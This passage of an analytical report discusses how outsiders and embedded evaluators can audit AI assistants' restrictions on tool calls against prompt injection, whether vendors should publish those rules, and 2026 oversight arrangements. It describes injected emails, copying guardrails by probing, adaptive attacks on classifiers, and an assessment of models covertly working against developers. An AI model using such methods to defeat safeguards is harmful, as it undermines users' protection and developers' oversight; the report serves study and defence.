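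A provider could also recognise a test and treat it differently from ordinary use, even without intending to deceive anyone. For example, an account that receives 300 nearly identical emails in an afternoon may well set off an abuse filter, and the tester would then be measuring the filter instead of the assistant's usual behaviour. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses queries without recognisable patterns to avoid detection. But its method compares the service with a genuine copy of the model on the tester's own computer, which nobody outside the company has for a proprietary assistant.

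### Would access to the inside settle it?

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that auditors need more than inputs and outputs. Four of their reasons bear on tool restrictions:

- Auditors cannot study a system's parts separately, and may not even know which parts it has.
- A finite number of queries cannot guarantee anything about a system without further assumptions.
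- The results depend on which inputs the auditor thought of trying, and a developer who knows the tests can fix the behaviour they cover without fixing the underlying problem.
- Language models' explanations of their own decisions tend not to reflect their actual reasoning.

Casper and colleagues recommend two more kinds of access. White-box access lets auditors examine a model's weights and internal computations and train it further. "Outside-the-box" access gives them information about how the developer built and deployed the system, such as source code, documentation and the results of internal tests.

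Casper and colleagues' argument is strong for tool restrictions, but here access to the code, settings and logs would be more useful than access to the weights. The weights could help an auditor study a trained reluctance, but they would reveal nothing about a rule in the orchestrator, which is outside the model. The code and settings would show that rule directly. A few lines of a log recording that the model proposed a calendar call and the software denied it would also show which of them blocked the call, which thousands of outside trials might not establish. Sharing those lines would carry much less risk of leaking trade secrets, the main security concern the paper discusses, than sharing the weights.

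An auditor who can read the source code still has to test the running product. A rule in the code may not be active for every account, or may not cover a tool that a developer added recently. If the rule exempts explicit requests and a model decides what counts as one, the auditor cannot predict the rule's effect from the code alone.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) supports such tests, arguing that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit and that the results are guaranteed to reflect how the system behaves in practice. This helps users because a single counterexample can refute a vendor's claim that its assistant always asks before opening the calendar, even if the tester doesn't know why it happened.

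Outside tests cannot establish how a product behaves unless they test the version people actually use. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) points out that ordinary users encounter the chat interface, while many researchers test the API because it is cheaper and easier. This matters even more for tool restrictions, because developers who call a model through the API usually supply the tools and the software around them. Tests of the model alone may therefore miss the vendor's own tool rules entirely. Even a test of the right app applies only to the accounts, devices and dates it covered.

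### How much to claim

The evidence a tester needs depends on how much she wants to claim. The table lists claims from easiest to hardest to support.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "The assistant refused this call" | One recorded trial with the date, account and app, and a message or other sign that the assistant refused. Without such a sign, she can claim only that the call apparently did not happen | The refusal may have been a chance event or a fault |
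| "It usually refuses calls of this kind" | Many trials with different wordings, on several accounts and days, along with the number of calls that ran and an upper bound | Other users may see something different, and an attacker may find an exception |
| "A rule exists" | A comparison in which only the source of the request changes, consistent refusals across wordings, and tests of the other explanations. A check visible in the app's traffic or a statement from the vendor would be much stronger | A well-trained model can look the same |
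| "The rule works like this" | Correct predictions, made in advance, for new cases in which the possible rules would give different results. To identify the mechanism, she also needs code, logs or a description from the vendor | Different designs can behave identically, and the vendor may have changed the rule since |
| "Nobody can get around the rule" | Outside tests cannot establish this. It requires an analysis of the design and its assumptions | The software may not match the design |

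By this standard, the published tests of Gemini support "a rule exists" only tentatively, since they include comparisons but no counts of trials.

A precise, modest claim is often more useful than a bold one. For example, a tester might write, "On 3 and 10 October, I tested the assistant in the web app with three personal accounts and 20 wordings. It ran none of the 60 calendar lookups that emails requested and 57 of the 60 that I typed." Another researcher could repeat that test a month later and see whether the result had changed.

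## Should vendors publish the rules?

If a vendor published a rule such as "Instructions in an email can never make the assistant open your calendar," the tester would not need her 120 trials. Few vendors publish rules this exact about their tools. They have better reasons to keep some protections unpublished than others.

### The case for secrecy

Attackers can use published rules to decide what to target. If a vendor lists its sensitive tools and leaves out the memory tool, for example, an attacker learns that memory is the weak spot.

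Yao and colleagues, who trained copies of commercial guardrails, make a similar argument. In their view, an attacker who has worked out a guardrail's design can plan later attacks almost as if he could see inside the system. He may also steal the guardrail itself, which the vendor paid to develop. They suggest three countermeasures:

- Monitor requests and responses for patterns that look like probing, and filter out those requests.
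- Withhold or obscure the answers to suspicious requests, so that a refusal reveals less.
- Keep changing the guardrail's policies, so that a copy goes out of date.

The paper doesn't test any of these. Monitoring looks the most promising against the paper's attack, because the training sets contained 3,600 and 4,200 prompts, and an account that sends thousands of odd prompts stands out. It would work less well against someone who only wants to infer a simple tool restriction, which may take a few dozen ordinary emails. Changing the policies looks less promising, because an attacker can cheaply train a new copy after each change.

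These measures also affect honest users. A user who gets a vague refusal can't tell whether the assistant has blocked an attack or malfunctioned. A policy change made without notice can stop a company's automated process overnight, and outside test results from before and after the change can't be compared.

### The case for disclosure

In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should cause no trouble if it fell into enemy hands. Only the key has to stay secret, and its users can easily change it. Security engineers now apply Kerckhoffs's principle more broadly, to mean that a protection should hold even when the attacker knows its design.

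A vendor can follow the principle without publishing its rules, as long as the rules would still work if they became public. The argument for publishing is that outsiders can then check the design, and a vendor that expects them to check has a reason to fix the weak points first. Rehberger's inferences about Gemini also suggest that secrecy may achieve little.

Business customers have a more practical reason to want the rules. Suppose a company connects an assistant to its customer database. If the administrator doesn't know whether a stranger's email blocks database lookups, she may add an unnecessary confirmation step or leave out a necessary one. As the earlier comparison of vendors found, she couldn't settle this from Google's posts on Gemini in Workspace.

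Publishing the rules also lets outsiders notice when a protection disappears. Suppose a researcher finds next year that an email can make Gemini open the calendar. If Google had published no rule against this, the researcher couldn't tell whether it had dropped a limit or the limit had never covered the calendar, and Google would have broken no promise. If it had published such a rule, one recorded trial would be enough to show that something was wrong.

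### Which protections need secrecy?

The cost of publishing can be written down roughly. Let $s_h$ be the success rate of attacks while the design is hidden, $s_k$ the rate once attackers know the design, and $q$ the probability that they work it out without the vendor's help. Staying silent gives an expected success rate of $qs_k+(1-q)s_h$, and publishing gives $s_k$. Publishing therefore raises the expected rate by

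$$(1-q)(s_k-s_h)$$

For a well-designed rule in code, both factors are small. Outsiders can often infer the rule from a short series of tests, and knowing it doesn't help an attacker much, since the rule applies regardless of the injection's wording. With the invented values $q=0.8$, $s_h=1\%$ and $s_k=2\%$, publishing raises the attacker's chance of success by 0.2 percentage points.

A classifier is different because an attacker who has its weights can try any number of wordings on his own computer without the vendor noticing. With $q=0.2$, $s_h=5\%$ and $s_k=40\%$, publishing the weights raises the expected success rate of an attack by 28 percentage points. In Kerckhoffs's terms, the weights are a little like a key, but retraining a classifier takes much longer than choosing a new key.

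Some rules in code don't fit this pattern. If a rule has a gap, $s_k$ may be far above $s_h$ until the vendor closes it. That justifies delaying publication, but not permanent secrecy. If a model decides which requests count as explicit, that part of the design has the same weaknesses as a classifier.

Secrecy also protects classifiers less than the invented numbers suggest. In the DeepMind tests, the attack programs adapted to each defence by trial and error, without reading a description of it. An attacker with his own account can do much the same unless the vendor limits or monitors his attempts. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) implies that a good result against a fixed set of attacks is weak evidence that a defence will hold against an attacker who adapts to it.

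### Publishing part of the design

A vendor can publish the rule and keep the detector private. OpenAI does this with links. It has published the rule that ChatGPT automatically loads only addresses in a public index, but it does not share the index itself. The vendor of an email assistant could similarly publish a rule such as "After reading mail from outside your company, the assistant asks before it changes anything," and keep private the classifier that looks for malicious messages. Publishing the rule gives an administrator most of what she needs, but very little if the whole rule is that a model decides what looks risky.

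For protections of that kind, a measured failure rate is more useful. If 0.08% of attacks succeed and a company's assistants read 10,000 malicious messages a year, the company should expect about eight successful attacks. Publishing the rate helps attackers very little. But the customer also needs to know how many attempts each attacker had, whether the attacks adapted to the defence, and which protections were switched on. The published rates for Claude Opus 4.8 vary so much between tests that a rate without these details could be badly misleading.

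The vendor usually chooses the test, too. At an October 2024 workshop, Rumman Chowdhury of the nonprofit Humane Intelligence criticised how "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves", according to Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024).

Telling customers about changes conflicts with Yao and colleagues' advice to keep changing the policies, but only if vendors handle rules and detectors the same way. A vendor could retrain its classifiers without notice and still announce changes to its rules. It would make sense to announce tightening and loosening at different times. During an attack, a vendor may have to tighten a rule at once and explain later. But it should tell customers before it drops a confirmation, because they may need to add their own.

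### Evaluators inside the companies

An evaluator with inside access can check an unpublished rule against the code and logs. Casper and colleagues count this among the things that outside tests cannot replace. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company. He said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", according to *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, an Indian Express article that carries a Reuters investigation. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match the pledge and spoke of "employee-like access".

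Within a week, Anthropic chose Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the work will include testing safeguards, and embedded evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic acknowledged that nobody has yet set standards for what such evaluators may see or how they should report it.

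Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for AI safety evaluations, but wants pooled or government money to fund such work in the long term, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 researchers published a letter calling for independent evaluators who have no other significant business with the AI companies and take no payment that depends on their findings. A fixed fee meets the second condition, but an evaluator that hopes for a renewed contract still has a reason to be lenient.

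*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes the principles OpenAI published on 22 September. Assessors would test safeguards with "grey box" access, meaning partial knowledge of how they work internally. They would also examine how agents interact with access controls under realistic conditions, which is close to testing a tool restriction. Labs would get time to fix problems before publication and could request redactions.

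Control over publication soon became the main dispute. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as recently as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict editorial control over the evaluators' reports. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said it wanted only to have confidential information redacted, not to approve full reports.

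Tighter control had a precedent. In a note published with its June assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, explained that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the post.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, lists the first four assessors. The table draws on Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and on OpenAI's and Apollo's terms as quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi.

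| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Four months; findings from talks with employees need OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof |
| Goodfire | Training runs, by analysing the models' internal workings | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |
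| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the survey METR had proposed; a second assessment awaits agreement on its scope |
| Transluce | OpenAI's own tests of model alignment | Six weeks; no published results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on requests for further access. But Transluce takes no payment and keeps editorial control except over redactions. It will publish which requests OpenAI refused, so readers of the public version will at least know where evidence is missing. It will also give the complete report to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

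Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say over much of what the assessors investigate. OpenAI also presents the programme as support for its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement from September, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A commitment to independent assessments is easier to meet than a promise of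 employee-like access.

For tool restrictions, what the assessors examine matters more than how long they have access. OpenAI's first phase focuses on models during training and internal use. None of the four assessments, as described, covers what an email can cause ChatGPT to do in a customer's account. Faculty's work on safeguards at Anthropic could include tool restrictions, but Anthropic has not said that it will.

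### The European Commission's requests

A regulator can demand details that a vendor has chosen not to publish. The Commission's AI Office gained enforcement powers over providers of general-purpose AI models on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set covered safety and security, including outside evaluations and how providers monitor models on the market. The other, sent to more than 30 companies, covered training data and copyright.

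The Commission did not say at first which companies it had asked for information. In October, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for digital policy, confirmed that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026).

Each request must state a deadline and the possible fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself, and the Commission is building secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). The office also oversees AI systems that a company builds on its own model, which should include assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini. However, the August requests were about models, so they may not have covered the software that controls which tools an assistant can call. Customers also would not learn a company's rules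 just because it explained them to the Commission.

### Who else may test?

Rehberger, Yair and most others who have inferred these limits worked from outside the vendors, using ordinary accounts. Their main official way to report findings is a bug bounty, in which a vendor pays for reports of flaws within a scope it defines. Google's bounty for the Chrome agent, for example, covers demonstrated breaches of the agent's boundaries. Someone who discovers only that a limit exists, or that it lasts one turn, has not breached anything and may well earn nothing. Even a report of a demonstrated attack may be ranked low, as Rehberger's memory report was.

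Researchers who find a flaw usually give the vendor time to fix it before they publish, often about 90 days. The wait protects users, but the published account may be out of date by the time readers see it, as Yair's was. The usual reason for waiting does not apply to a researcher who has found a protection and no flaw, because the vendor has nothing to fix.

Terms of service are a greater obstacle. They commonly forbid reverse engineering and attempts to get around safety measures, and a vendor could read either ban as covering a test like the two-by-two comparison. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre and colleagues, 2024) argues that such terms, and the way companies enforce them, discourage good-faith research because researchers fear losing their accounts or facing legal action. Longpre and colleagues asked AI developers to commit to a legal safe harbour, which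 would protect good-faith safety research from lawsuits, and a technical one, which would protect it from account suspensions. They considered the companies' own researcher access programmes a poor substitute, partly because the companies choose who takes part.

Speakers at the October 2024 workshop were still calling for these protections, which Freedom to Tinker contrasted with the legal cover and reporting channels that software security already had. The embedded programmes of 2026 give selected organisations access under contract, but they do not supply these protections and change nothing for researchers with ordinary accounts.

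A vendor could start with a narrow promise not to suspend or sue anyone who tests its assistant with harmless requests, using their own accounts and data. This would cover the umbrella appointment and the emails testers send themselves, but not attacks on other users. The vendor could still limit the number of requests to protect its servers.
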